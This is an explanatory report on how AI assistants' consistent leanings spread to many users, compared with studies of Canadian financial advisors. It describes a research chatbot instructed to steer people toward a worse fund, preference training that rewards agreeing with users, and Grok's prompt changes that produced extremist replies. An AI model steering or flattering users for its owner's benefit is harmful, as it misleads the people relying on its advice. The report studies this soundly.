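# How AI advisors pass their own systematic leanings on to many users

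## What it means for an advisor to pass on a belief

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People now ask these programs how to invest their savings, what a symptom might mean and where a candidate stands. They would once have asked a professional or a relative, or used a search engine. Any advisor can pass on personal views along with knowledge. Economists who studied Canadian investors found that human financial advisors put clients into portfolios much like the advisors' own, with the same mistakes. An AI assistant may pass on its leanings in a similar way to far more people, because one model answers all of them.

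### One saver and a million others

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask an assistant about spending and about dividing their savings between shares and safer options. One respondent was 25, earned about $75,000 a year and wanted to know where to put money as interest rates fell. The researchers adapted this question to a simulated saver aged 26, with an income of $68,810 and about $24,000 in savings, and sent it to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model. The model recommended an emergency fund and, for money that could be left invested for five years or more, cheap funds that track the whole stock market, but it didn't specify how much to put in each. A second model, following fixed rules, converted the advice into amounts. It assigned about $12,400 of that year's new savings to share funds and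 $5,400 to safe assets, or roughly 70% to shares. Across all the simulated savers, the recommended holding of shares averaged about 65% of wealth.

Suppose a million other people ask the same model how much to hold in shares. The answers they get will differ, partly for good reasons such as age (GPT-5.2's figure falls after about 45) and partly by chance. A language model picks its words with some randomness, so a saver who asks twice might hear 60% and then 75%. This random variation is called *noise*. It has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many users. A *leaning* is a consistent tendency in an advisor's answers toward one side of a question. If the best figure for these savers were 60% on average and the model's answers averaged 65%, the model would lean 5 percentage points toward shares. Saying that the model "believes" in shares means only that its answers tend that way.

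A leaning is not necessarily an error. Textbook theory also supports a high share for someone with decades of earnings ahead, so whether 65% is too much depends on the standard used.

Averaging over many savers reduces noise but not a leaning. Suppose noise typically moves an answer 10 points up or down, twice the size of a 5-point leaning. For a single saver, the noise then matters more, and a small average error across all savers doesn't help someone who happened to hear 80%. But if the errors from noise are independent, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of savers. For a million savers it is typically 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points, while the leaning still shifts the average by 5 points.

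Variations in an advisor's answers are not always independent across users. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe AI Watchman, their project that sends language models the same questions every week. In September 2025, they found that OpenAI's GPT-5 refused prompts about abortion more often than usual, then returned to its usual rate a week later. This brief change looks like noise in a year's data, but it made refusal more likely for everyone who asked about abortion that week.

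An advisor has a *conflict of interest* when it has a reason to give advice that serves itself or its owner. Like the effect of a sincere mistaken belief, the effect of this interest on advice does not average out across users, because an owner who profits from a product does so whoever the customer is. An observer who sees only the answers may not be able to tell self-interest from honest error, but the two need different remedies. A ban on commissions, for example, would not correct an advisor who honestly holds the wrong view.

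Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, deliberately built a one-sided chatbot. Their participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was worse whatever the market did because of its fees. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random for each participant. Compared with participants who got no advice, the share choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Only the instruction differed between the two cases. Because the promoted fund varied between participants, the two effects largely offset each other across the experiment. A bank with one fund to sell would steer every customer the same way. Telling customers about the bank's interest might not help much, because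 the chatbot was no less effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed that the bank stood to gain.

The owners of general-purpose assistants also have interests. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* defends advertising by arguing that relevant options have real value "when people are close to a decision", as long as the labels are clear and the options useful. Advertising income gives the company a motive, but whether that motive affects ChatGPT's answers would have to be measured.

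### How developers build an assistant

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that writes text one small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. In *pretraining*, the developer sets those numbers by having the program predict the text of a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents. If most of the personal finance writing in that collection favors shares, the model's answers will probably tend to favor them too, even if nobody intended it.

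A model fresh from pretraining continues text and makes a poor advisor, so developers train it further. A large part of this later work is *preference training*. People, or other models used in their place, compare several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Habits that the raters consistently reward will become more common, even those that have little to do with good advice, such as agreeing with the user. Developers can also use later training to weaken a leaning. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which exposing models to diverse viewpoints at this stage led them to summarize several positions instead of taking one.

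The finished model then becomes part of a product. The *system prompt* consists of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually where the user can't see them. A company can change the answers overnight by rewriting this prompt, without changing the model, and Metaxa and Engler complain that companies are inconsistent about disclosing such changes. Many assistants can also run a *web search* before they reply, so their answers depend partly on the pages the search returns. Many also have a *memory* of the user. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others followed. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a debt to their parents. ChatGPT can save the remark as a "financial memory" and use it in later conversations about money. Users can also connect their bank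 accounts.

Everyone who uses a model gets the results of the same pretraining and preference training, and everyone who uses a product in its standard form gets more or less the same system prompt. A leaning from any of these sources tends to reach all users alike. Memory differs between users, so it can lead to different answers even when two users ask the same question.

### Four steps from a model to its users

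*Transmission* is the whole path by which an advisor's leaning ends up in what users believe or do. It has four steps:

1. The model has a leaning.
2. The leaning shows in the advice that the model gives.
3. A user adopts part of that advice.
4. Many users adopt the same part.

Each step can fail even when the ones before it hold, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A researcher might find that a model's answers to a political questionnaire fall mostly on one side, but voters who ask the model about a candidate may never see that leaning. Google, for example, at first restricted what its Gemini model would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. A model that declines to answer passes on no view of the candidates. An instruction in the system prompt to present both sides of every question, or a web search that finds good sources, could have a similar effect.

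The third step depends on the user. *Uptake*, written w, is the share of the gap between a user's prior view and the advice that the user closes after receiving it:

w = (view after − view before) / (advice − view before)

A saver plans to hold 40% in shares, is advised to hold 65%, and settles on 50%. The saver has closed 10 points of a 25-point gap, so the weight given to the advice, w, is 0.4. This weight ranges from 0, when the saver ignores the advice, to 1, when the saver adopts it fully. If 5 points of the recommended 65% came from the advisor's leaning, the saver has taken on 2 of them.

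Using an assistant is therefore different from being influenced by it. In the survey behind HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026), 57% of affluent American investors said they use AI for financial and investment tasks. Only 19% named AI as the source of their last investment idea, and 7% called it the most influential factor in their last decision. These figures may be unreliable because HSBC sells human advice and people can misjudge what influenced them. The same release reports that 86% of American investors thought AI had influenced their returns, more than the 57% who use it, so the two questions presumably went to different groups. None of the figures measures uptake, because nobody recorded what the investors intended before they asked.

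The fourth step fails when users adopt different things. They may consult assistants with different leanings, or ask one assistant such different questions that its leaning rarely comes up. When users adopt the same thing, they may also grow more alike. *Homogenization* is a fall in the differences between users' beliefs or choices, whether or not their average becomes more accurate. For example, if one saver has 20% in shares, another has 80%, and both are advised to hold 65%, an uptake of 0.4 moves the first to 38% and the second to 74%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 36, and their average rises from 50% to 56%. The new average is more accurate if the right average for the pair is 60%, and less accurate if it is 50%.

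Advice can make users more alike even when it has no systematic leaning. Sound advice, if it were the same for both savers, would narrow the gap between them by the same proportion. A leaning can also shift users' beliefs without making them more alike. An assistant that always recommended 5 points more than the user already held would push both savers up by 2 points and leave the gap at 60. Researchers thus have three things to measure: the advice a model tends to give, what its users come to believe, and whether those users become more alike.

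### How many people ask

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people are in a position to receive such advice, though the results vary widely with the wording. Opinium's *AI and Investing* reports that 54% of British retail investors have used AI for investment information. A Fidelity International study from about the same time, reported in Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026), found that only 23% use AI to help inform their decisions. The Opinium figure includes people who have looked something up only once, which probably explains much of the difference.

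American figures on the use of AI for financial advice depend just as heavily on who answers. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports a Gallup survey in which 18% of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had sought it from AI. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so about 14% of all adults had sought it from AI. According to *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), the survey covered people aged 21 and over, and just 3% had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. By contrast, 48% of the sample in Choukhmane and colleagues' study had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. Those respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and are probably more comfortable with such tools than the average American.

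The surveys agree more closely on health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is perhaps the use closest to advice in the strict sense. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. Its March poll, reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. Together, the two results suggest that most people who ask AI about health do so at least monthly.

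Fewer people consult an AI assistant about how to vote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the polling center AP-NORC, reports that before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Polls that asked people to predict their own use gave less consistent results. In a May poll by the firm Change Research, published in the caucusai newsletter article *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Metaxa and Engler cite a February poll in which 39% of voters said they were likely to use one for questions about candidates or elections.

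| Topic | Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Opinium | 836 UK retail investors, June 2026 | Have used AI for information related to investing | 54% |
| Money | Professional Paraplanner | UK retail investors, published June 2026 | Use AI to help inform investment decisions | 23% |
| Money | HSBC | 1,128 US investors with at least $100,000 to invest, January–February 2026 | Use AI for financial and investment tasks | 57% |
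| Money | Kemp | US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year, spring 2026 | Sought it from AI tools | 18% |
| Health | Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Health | KFF | 2,480 US adults, May 2026 | Use AI for health information and advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Politics | Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
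| Politics | caucusai | 1,892 respondents, weighted to match registered voters, May 2026 | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |

Surveys like these seldom measure how many people rely on the same model, but company figures give some idea. OpenAI said in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month come to ChatGPT for help with budgeting, investments and other money matters, though a good deal of that help must be plain arithmetic. *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that by the end of July the company was claiming more than a billion active users for its models. Choukhmane and colleagues' respondents also used ChatGPT more often than any other assistant for financial advice. ChatGPT's users do not all get the same model, however, because OpenAI runs several at once and replaces them every few months.

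## How financial advisors pass their beliefs on to clients

In 2012, nearly half of Canadian households reported using a financial advisor, and advisor-directed accounts held about 80% of the country's retail investments. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) uses records from four Canadian firms to measure how far advisors shape what their clients own. The records cover more than 10,000 advisors and 800,000 clients, trade by trade. These advisors sold mutual funds. They could recommend trades and place orders, but clients made the decisions. At the start of each relationship, the advisor also filled in a "Know Your Client" form on the client's risk tolerance, income, wealth, investment horizon and financial knowledge. These forms made it possible to compare what an advisor had learned about a client with what the client came to own.

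The study examined each client's *risky share*, the fraction of the portfolio held in stocks, and *home bias*, the fraction of those stocks that is Canadian. In an earlier version with the same title (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), the median account held about C$27,000 and the median risky share was 70%.

### Separating the advisor from the client

An advisor's clients may hold a lot of shares because of the advisor, or simply because they are young and comfortable with risk. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. A computer chooses the weight of each predictor so that the predictions fit the data as closely as possible.

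They first predicted each client's risky share from the client's own traits. Clients with the lowest risk tolerance held about 40% in shares on average and those with the highest about 80%, so advisors responded to what clients told them. But together, the traits explained only 12% of the variation in risky share. One reason may be that about half the clients described their risk tolerance as "moderate", which does little to distinguish them.

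The 12% alone is weak evidence against advisors. Foerster and colleagues point out that a study of Swedish investors explained about as little with similar traits. The more telling result came when they added the identity of the advisor:

risky share = effect of client traits + effect of the year + advisor fixed effect + remainder

An *advisor fixed effect* is the part of clients' choices that one advisor's clients share after accounting for their own characteristics. Suppose an advisor has three clients whose traits predict risky shares of 55%, 65% and 75%, but who actually hold 68%, 73% and 87%. They exceed their predictions by 13, 8 and 12 points, so the advisor's fixed effect is about 11 points. If some had been well above their predictions and others equally far below, the effect would be close to zero. The model estimates the effects of thousands of advisors together with the weights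 on client traits. Adding so many estimated effects would improve the fit by chance even if advisors made no difference, so the researchers used a version of the percentage of variation explained that corrects for this.

Including advisor effects raised the explained variation in risky share from 12% to 30%. For home bias, client traits explained 4% of the variation and advisor effects a further 24%. The home bias result is perhaps more revealing, because theory gives little reason for the best mix of Canadian and foreign shares to depend on a client's age or risk tolerance.

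The differences between advisors are also large in practical terms. Foerster and colleagues ranked advisors by their fixed effects and found that a client whose advisor was at the 75th percentile held 20 percentage points more of their portfolio in risky assets than a client with the same traits whose advisor was at the 25th. That is about the same as the difference between clients with "low to moderate" risk tolerance and those with "high". For home bias, the gap between the two percentiles was 32 percentage points.

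### Advisors' own portfolios

Many advisors kept their personal investments at their own firm, so the researchers could see what they held. In the 2014 version, an advisor with 10 percentage points more in shares had clients with about 2.5 points more, after adjusting for the clients' traits. For home bias, the figure was 3.3 points. These results suggest *projection*, in which advisors recommend what they themselves prefer or hold. The 2.5 points reflect both how far advisors recommended their own mix and how far clients followed the advice. The records show only the final portfolio, so they cannot separate the two.

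Projection explains only part of what an advisor's clients have in common. Clients of advisors aged 60 or over held about 10 percentage points more in shares than clients of the youngest advisors, even though older advisors did not hold more shares themselves. Foerster and colleagues suggest that older advisors may respond more to the higher commissions on share funds because they have fewer working years left in which a bad reputation could hurt them.

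A similar risky share is also weak evidence of an advisor's motives, because an advisor could hold cheap index funds, put clients into expensive funds, and still have the same proportion in shares as the clients. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, therefore examined habits that critics often blame on self-interest. They used records from two of the same firms, covering more than 4,000 advisors and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013.

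Their comparison covers four habits: chasing returns (buying funds that have recently done well), preferring active management (paying a manager to pick investments rather than track an index), trading often, and underdiversifying (taking risks that a broader portfolio would spread). The table gives averages from Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), a longer draft whose figures differ slightly from those in the published paper.

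| Habit | Measure | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing returns | Rank of purchased funds by past-year return (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Active management | Share of assets in index or other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Frequent trading | Yearly turnover, general accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Frequent trading | Yearly turnover, retirement accounts | 31% | 39% |
| Underdiversification | Yearly volatility not due to the world market | 7.3% | 8.1% |

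Advisors showed all of these habits at least as strongly as their clients did. They also paid slightly more for their funds, with yearly expenses averaging 2.44% of assets compared with 2.35% for clients. After costs, both groups earned about 3% a year less than passive investments with similar exposure to market risks. The paper reports this shortfall as a net return of −3%, but a client could still make money in a good year. On the average client account of C$55,300, the shortfall is about C$1,700 a year. The advisors' figure includes the commissions they earned on their own purchases. Without those commissions, they would have done worse than their clients.

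Advisors and their clients also often bought the same funds at the same time. When an advisor bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one of the advisor's clients bought it in the same month. For the clients of a randomly chosen advisor, the chance never exceeded 4%.

### Like-minded clients, self-interest and sincere error

Clients may share their advisors' beliefs because they picked someone who already agreed with them. To test this, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied clients whose advisor had died, retired or left the industry. Changes in the clients' own views did not cause these switches, and few clients seem to have shopped around for a new advisor. About 85% stayed with the firm, and 87% of those who stayed went to the same new advisor, usually because that advisor had taken over the whole client list.

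Since these clients had at least two advisors, the researchers could also estimate a fixed effect for each client, which captures everything about a person that stays constant, including tastes that no form records. Client effects alone explained 31% of the variation in fund fees, and adding advisor effects raised this to 48%. If advisors had merely attracted like-minded clients, adding advisor effects should have explained little more. Foerster and colleagues ran a similar test and found that when clients changed advisors, their portfolios moved away from the old advisor's usual mix and toward the new one's.

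The timing of purchases also fits this account. Before clients changed advisors, more than 5% of their purchases coincided with their current advisor's purchase of the same fund, compared with 1% for their future advisor. After the change, the overlap with the new advisor more than quadrupled, which clients' long-standing tastes are unlikely to explain.

So advisors do influence their clients, but they might do so for selfish reasons. A plain conflict of interest would lead advisors to sell clients expensive funds and buy better ones for themselves, which is not what these advisors did. There is a subtler possibility. An advisor might buy an expensive fund as a sales technique, in order to tell clients "I own this myself", and recover the cost through commissions. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this idea in four ways:

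- **After leaving the industry.** More than 400 advisors stopped advising during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. They had nobody left to persuade, but they still chased returns and favored active funds. Compared with other funds of the same type, theirs were as expensive as before. Inertia can't explain this, because they traded more than they had as advisors.
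- **Before joining it.** People who later became advisors already had much the same habits as clients. They bought funds with an average past-year rank of 67, against 64 once they were advising.
- **When the cost was high.** Holding bad funds for show costs more when an advisor's own portfolio is large relative to the clients' assets. Such advisors should therefore have resembled their clients less. In fact they resembled them more: for chasing returns, the estimated link between advisor and clients was 0.36 for the relatively largest portfolios and 0.11 for the smallest.
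- **In funds that only the advisor bought.** An advisor has no reason to buy a bad fund for show without selling it to clients. But advisors would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

The tests of advisors before and after their careers also count against the psychological explanation that advisors follow their own advice to avoid feeling like hypocrites. They do so less decisively, because a retired advisor may still want to feel that the old advice was right. Some future advisors may also have picked up their habits from their own advisors.

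Together these results make a strong case that many advisors sincerely believed in what they sold, but they do not rule out conflicts of interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier paper on the same question, found that advisors sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The 2018 draft also raises the possibility that the conflict lies with the firm, since a company that profits from expensive funds can hire advisors who sincerely believe in them. The researchers doubt that this happened at the two firms they studied, where advisors were franchisees and the firm checked little beyond their licenses.

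Australia and the United Kingdom banned commissions in 2012 and 2013. If advisors elsewhere are sincerely mistaken as often as those in this sample, such bans will improve advice less than regulators hope. Training or screening advisors might improve it more, but regulators would then have to decide what good advice is.

### Leanings that advisors share and leanings that differ

A fixed effect measures how one advisor differs from the others. If every advisor put clients into expensive active funds, all the fixed effects for fees could be zero even though every client overpaid. Comparing AI models only with one another would likewise miss any leaning they all share. Linnainmaa and colleagues found the advisors' shared leaning only because they also had an outside standard, the return on passive investments.

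By that standard, the shared leaning was large. The average client had 98.5% of fund assets in active funds, although more than half of the 100 largest Canadian fund families offered a passive fund. Moving clients from one typical advisor to another would not have helped, and averaging over thousands of advisors does not remove a leaning they share. It is harder to tell how much of the leaning came from advisors, because index funds had only about 1.5% of the whole Canadian fund market at the time. Advisors may have been repeating what the rest of the industry believed.

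The differences between advisors tend to cancel out across many advisors. If the 20-point gap in risky share comes from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a typical advisor is about 15 points above or below the average. With 5,000 independent advisors who had equal numbers of clients, the average client's risky share would typically shift by only about 15/√5,000, or 0.2 points, compared with 15 points if everyone had the same advisor. The real figure for Canada is above 0.2 because some advisors had hundreds of clients and others only one.

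Differences between advisors do not average out for an individual client. Linnainmaa and colleagues sorted advisors into ten groups by the performance of their own portfolios. Clients of the worst group earned about 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the best. When advisors were sorted by how well they diversified, the avoidable risk in clients' portfolios was 5.2% a year for the best group and 8.4% for the worst. Competition did not correct the problem, since advisors who bought expensive and poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

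### What clients gain

Comparing advised clients with a passive portfolio assumes that they would otherwise have held one, but many might have left their money in the bank. *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 2001 rule change that put mutual fund dealers in five of Canada's ten provinces under stricter oversight. Complying was expensive, and the share of households with an advisor fell by about 3 percentage points from 35%, compared with the other provinces. The average portion of household savings held in stocks fell by 1.7 points. Dividing the second fall by the first gives an estimate that having an advisor raises that portion by 52 points. The same method estimates that an advisor makes a household 44 points more likely to own any stocks.

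These numbers apply to households whose use of an advisor depended on the rule, and market participation fell most among those with little wealth, but the effects are still large. If shares return 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, as Foerster and colleagues assume, holding another 52 points of a portfolio in shares adds about 3.1 points a year to a household's expected return. Advised portfolios in the 2017 study cost 2.5% a year, so the household's expected return is slightly higher after costs, though with more risk. A leaning toward shares common to all advisors may therefore correct many savers' mistake of holding too few on their own.

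Advisors may also help clients stay calm. *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2018) found that clients who lost their advisor and had to switch to a new one before the 2007–2009 financial crisis were 8 percentage points less likely to stay in the stock market throughout it. The researchers attribute this to trust, which takes time to build.

Whether advisors' leaning towards shares looks like a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 37,000 advised retirees at two Canadian firms. The retirees held 60% to 70% in shares well into old age, at least twice what common rules of thumb recommend. Taking into account which advisor each retiree had raised the explained variation in shareholdings from 7% to 36%. Retired advisors held about as much in shares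 as their clients, so the leaning looks sincere here too. But Cole and colleagues calculate that such holdings suit a household with moderate risk aversion, a safe pension and modest savings. If retirees without advisors hold few shares because they are too pessimistic about returns, correcting this would be worth 0.6% of assets a year based on historical returns, and 1.5% based on the retirees' own pessimistic expectations. Both figures assume this pessimism, which the researchers inferred from portfolios and did not measure.

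*The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) found that advisors at a large Swiss retail bank hurt their clients' stock trading performance but reduced some of the clients' own biases.

### From portfolios to beliefs

The two main Canadian studies cover no other country and no year after 2013. The advisors they studied could not sell individual shares and worked for mutual fund dealers, which handled about 55% of advised assets in Canada. Five financial institutions also gave data and C$55,000 in research funding to the university of one author, Alessandro Previtero. This support is a reason for some caution about the finding that many advisors did not act in bad faith, although that finding is hardly flattering to them.

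A more basic limit is that the researchers saw only portfolios, not beliefs. An advisor who buys last year's winners may expect them to keep winning, or may just enjoy owning them. A client may agree to the same purchase without any opinion about it, so the advisor's leaning can show up in the client's portfolio without changing the client's beliefs.

An advisor's leaning can depend on what information the advisor sees. Andries, Bonelli and Sraer (2024), in *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias*, studied a French brokerage whose advisors could see which of a client's stocks had gained or lost money since purchase. In January 2018 the firm removed this information from the advisors' screens, though clients could still see it. Many investors sell winners too readily and hold on to losers, a habit economists call the disposition effect. Before the change, clients who spoke to their advisor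 every week or two were 1.5 times as likely to sell a stock that had gained as one that had lost. Afterwards the ratio fell to 1.1, below that of clients who seldom spoke to their advisors. The advisors had apparently been reinforcing the habit, and the firm weakened it just by removing the information.

In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) report an experiment they ran in the Boston area in 2012 to test whether advice changes what clients believe. Participants ranked seven parts of an investment strategy, such as keeping fees low or picking good stocks, by importance. The researchers used the rankings to compute a score from −4 (strongly in favor of active investing) to +4 (strongly in favor of passive). Each participant then watched a randomly chosen four-to-six-minute video in which an actor playing an advisor recommended one approach or the other. Afterwards,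 participants ranked the seven parts again.

People rated advice lower when it contradicted their earlier views, but it still changed those views. Among people who had favored active investing, those who saw the passive video scored 3.4 points further toward passive than those who saw the active video. The videos also affected which of six funds participants chose, a choice that determined how one participant's $3,000 prize would be invested. People who had favored active investing were 58 percentage points more likely to choose an index fund if they saw the passive video, and people who had favored passive investing were 47 percentage points more likely to choose an active fund if they saw the active video. The researchers measured all this in the same session, so they could not tell how long the new beliefs lasted.

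Participants who knew more about finance changed their views only after the video favoring passive investing, which most academic research supports. Those who knew less, and had the most to gain from good advice, moved about equally far in either direction, so they were also the easiest to mislead.

Schoar and Sun also varied what the advisor disclosed about pay. Participants moved 0.77 points further toward the advice when the advisor reported earning a flat fee instead of commissions, and this difference was larger among those who knew less. Participants seem to have understood that a commission is a reason to doubt the advice. Greubel and colleagues did not find this caution among their chatbot's users.

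## Where a model's leanings come from

Linnainmaa and colleagues showed that many Canadian advisors sincerely believed in the funds they sold, but could not tell from portfolio records where those beliefs came from. A language model's leanings are easier to trace in principle, because its developer builds it in stages and a researcher with access can change one stage without changing the others. Outsiders seldom have that access, so the evidence is better for some stages than for others.

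### The text a model learns from

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested the pretraining stage directly. They took two small existing models and continued their pretraining on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, the center or the right. Then they gave each version a political questionnaire. Left- or right-leaning text generally moved the answers in its own direction, though most of the shifts were small. The text alone caused these shifts, since nobody had rated any answers or written any instructions.

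Both models were tiny by current standards, and nobody outside the large developers can repeat the experiment on a leading assistant. A rougher test is to compare answers across languages. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom produced answers more favorable to those countries' governments. The most likely reason is that the text available in those languages is more favorable to those governments, although developers may also do less of the later training in those languages.

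In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and found that most of the mainstream ones scored left of center. They attribute this partly to training text from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia. They may be right, but developers rarely publish the mix of text they train on, so it is hard to check how much either site contributes.

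### Raters and written rules

A *base model* is a model that has only been through pretraining. Comparing it with the finished version shows what the later training added. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using questions from American opinion polls. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate, lower-income and Christian Americans. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated, well-off and non-religious Americans.

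The later training also made answers more uniform. One of the trained models put a probability of more than 99% on approving of President Joe Biden, though Americans were divided on him. Training had changed the model's leaning and removed most of the noise around it. The people who rated answers may have passed on their own views, but they also worked from the company's guidelines, and the comparison can't separate the two influences.

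Developers can use the same stage to produce a leaning on purpose. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings tests and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. The researchers asked each question three times, and Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions. Some answers were garbled, such as "agreeStrongly". Brookings attributes Arya's politics to *fine-tuning*, the general term for further training on chosen examples. But it did not test the model from which Gab built Arya, so a system prompt may be partly responsible.

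The developer's written policy for how the model should behave shapes both the raters' judgments and the examples. The large companies have chosen different aims. OpenAI aims for objectivity in its policy, the Model Spec, Anthropic aims for "even-handedness", and Meta wants its Llama models to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Google has more recently moved toward presenting both sides too.

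The effect of a policy is hard to isolate because the policy reaches users only through training, system prompts and filters, but failures sometimes make it visible. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and the American Founding Fathers. Brookings suggests that Google had overcorrected for racial bias during training. If so, Google's attempt to remove one leaning introduced another in every picture to which the correction applied.

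### The system prompt and the Grok episodes

A system prompt is much easier to study than training, because anyone with access to a model can run the same questions with two different prompts. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors ran an experiment of this kind, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. With a small change to the prompt, many models took a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the answers.

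The best-known changes outside a laboratory involved Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies had stopped by then. xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

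Around July 6, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompts telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line and suspended Grok's replies on X the same day.

In an apology on July 12, xAI gave a somewhat different cause. It said an update late on July 7 had reactivated old code, along with instructions to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post being answered. This led Grok to echo extremist posts. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI stressed that the underlying model had not changed. The deleted line may also have contributed, since both sets of instructions were in force at the same time. On either account, instructions in the prompt changed Grok's answers without any new training.

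A third change that July was less dramatic but perhaps more relevant to ordinary advice. When a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok answered that the threat was low birth rates. Brookings also cites a *New York Times* comparison, which found that answers to more than half of a set of political questions had moved to the right between the May and July versions. Brookings attributes the shift to fine-tuning, but a prompt change seems at least as likely for the overnight change, since retraining and testing a large model usually takes longer than a night.

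### The pages a search returns

An assistant that searches the web might take on the leaning of the sources it finds. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, is close to a test of this. It runs on Perplexity, a general AI search service, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned it to be conservative. The obvious adjustment was to its sources, since it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. Its quiz answers were still left of center on both economic and social questions.

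This suggests that a slanted choice of sources does not easily override a leaning the model already has. But a political quiz is a poor test of search, because its questions are about opinions and many of the articles the chatbot cited had little to do with the question. For example, only one of the sources for its answer about funding public broadcasters was about broadcasting.

Sources probably matter more for questions of fact. Metaxa and Engler report that models did poorly at checking factual claims on their own and much better with a curated database of earlier fact-checks. But assistants can still misreport good sources. When the BBC gave four assistants its own news stories and asked about them, 19% of the answers introduced factual errors.

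Retrieved text can also reach a model in less obvious ways than through a search. According to xAI, the trouble in July began when Grok copied the tone of the posts it was answering.

### Stable for months, different overnight

Neither the numbers that make up a model nor its system prompt changes between updates, so a leaning measured on Monday will usually still be there on Friday. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the model either, unless the developer later trains on it. A human advisor might reconsider after an argument with a client, but a user who talks a model out of a view changes that view only for that conversation, or at most for later ones through the product's memory.

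A developer updates a model by replacing its weights, its prompt or both, and every user gets the new version within hours or days. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the Brookings quiz questions, always with some added context. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, 2025, refused far more often, and sometimes wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily and only because the researchers insisted.

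A model's answers can change without any announcement. Metaxa and Engler found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing more questions about Israel in August 2025. They also cite a four-month monitoring project that recorded sudden changes in answers about the 2024 presidential election a few months before the vote. Neither finding shows what caused the change. Only repeated testing could have revealed the changes, because nobody can go back and put new questions to an old version.

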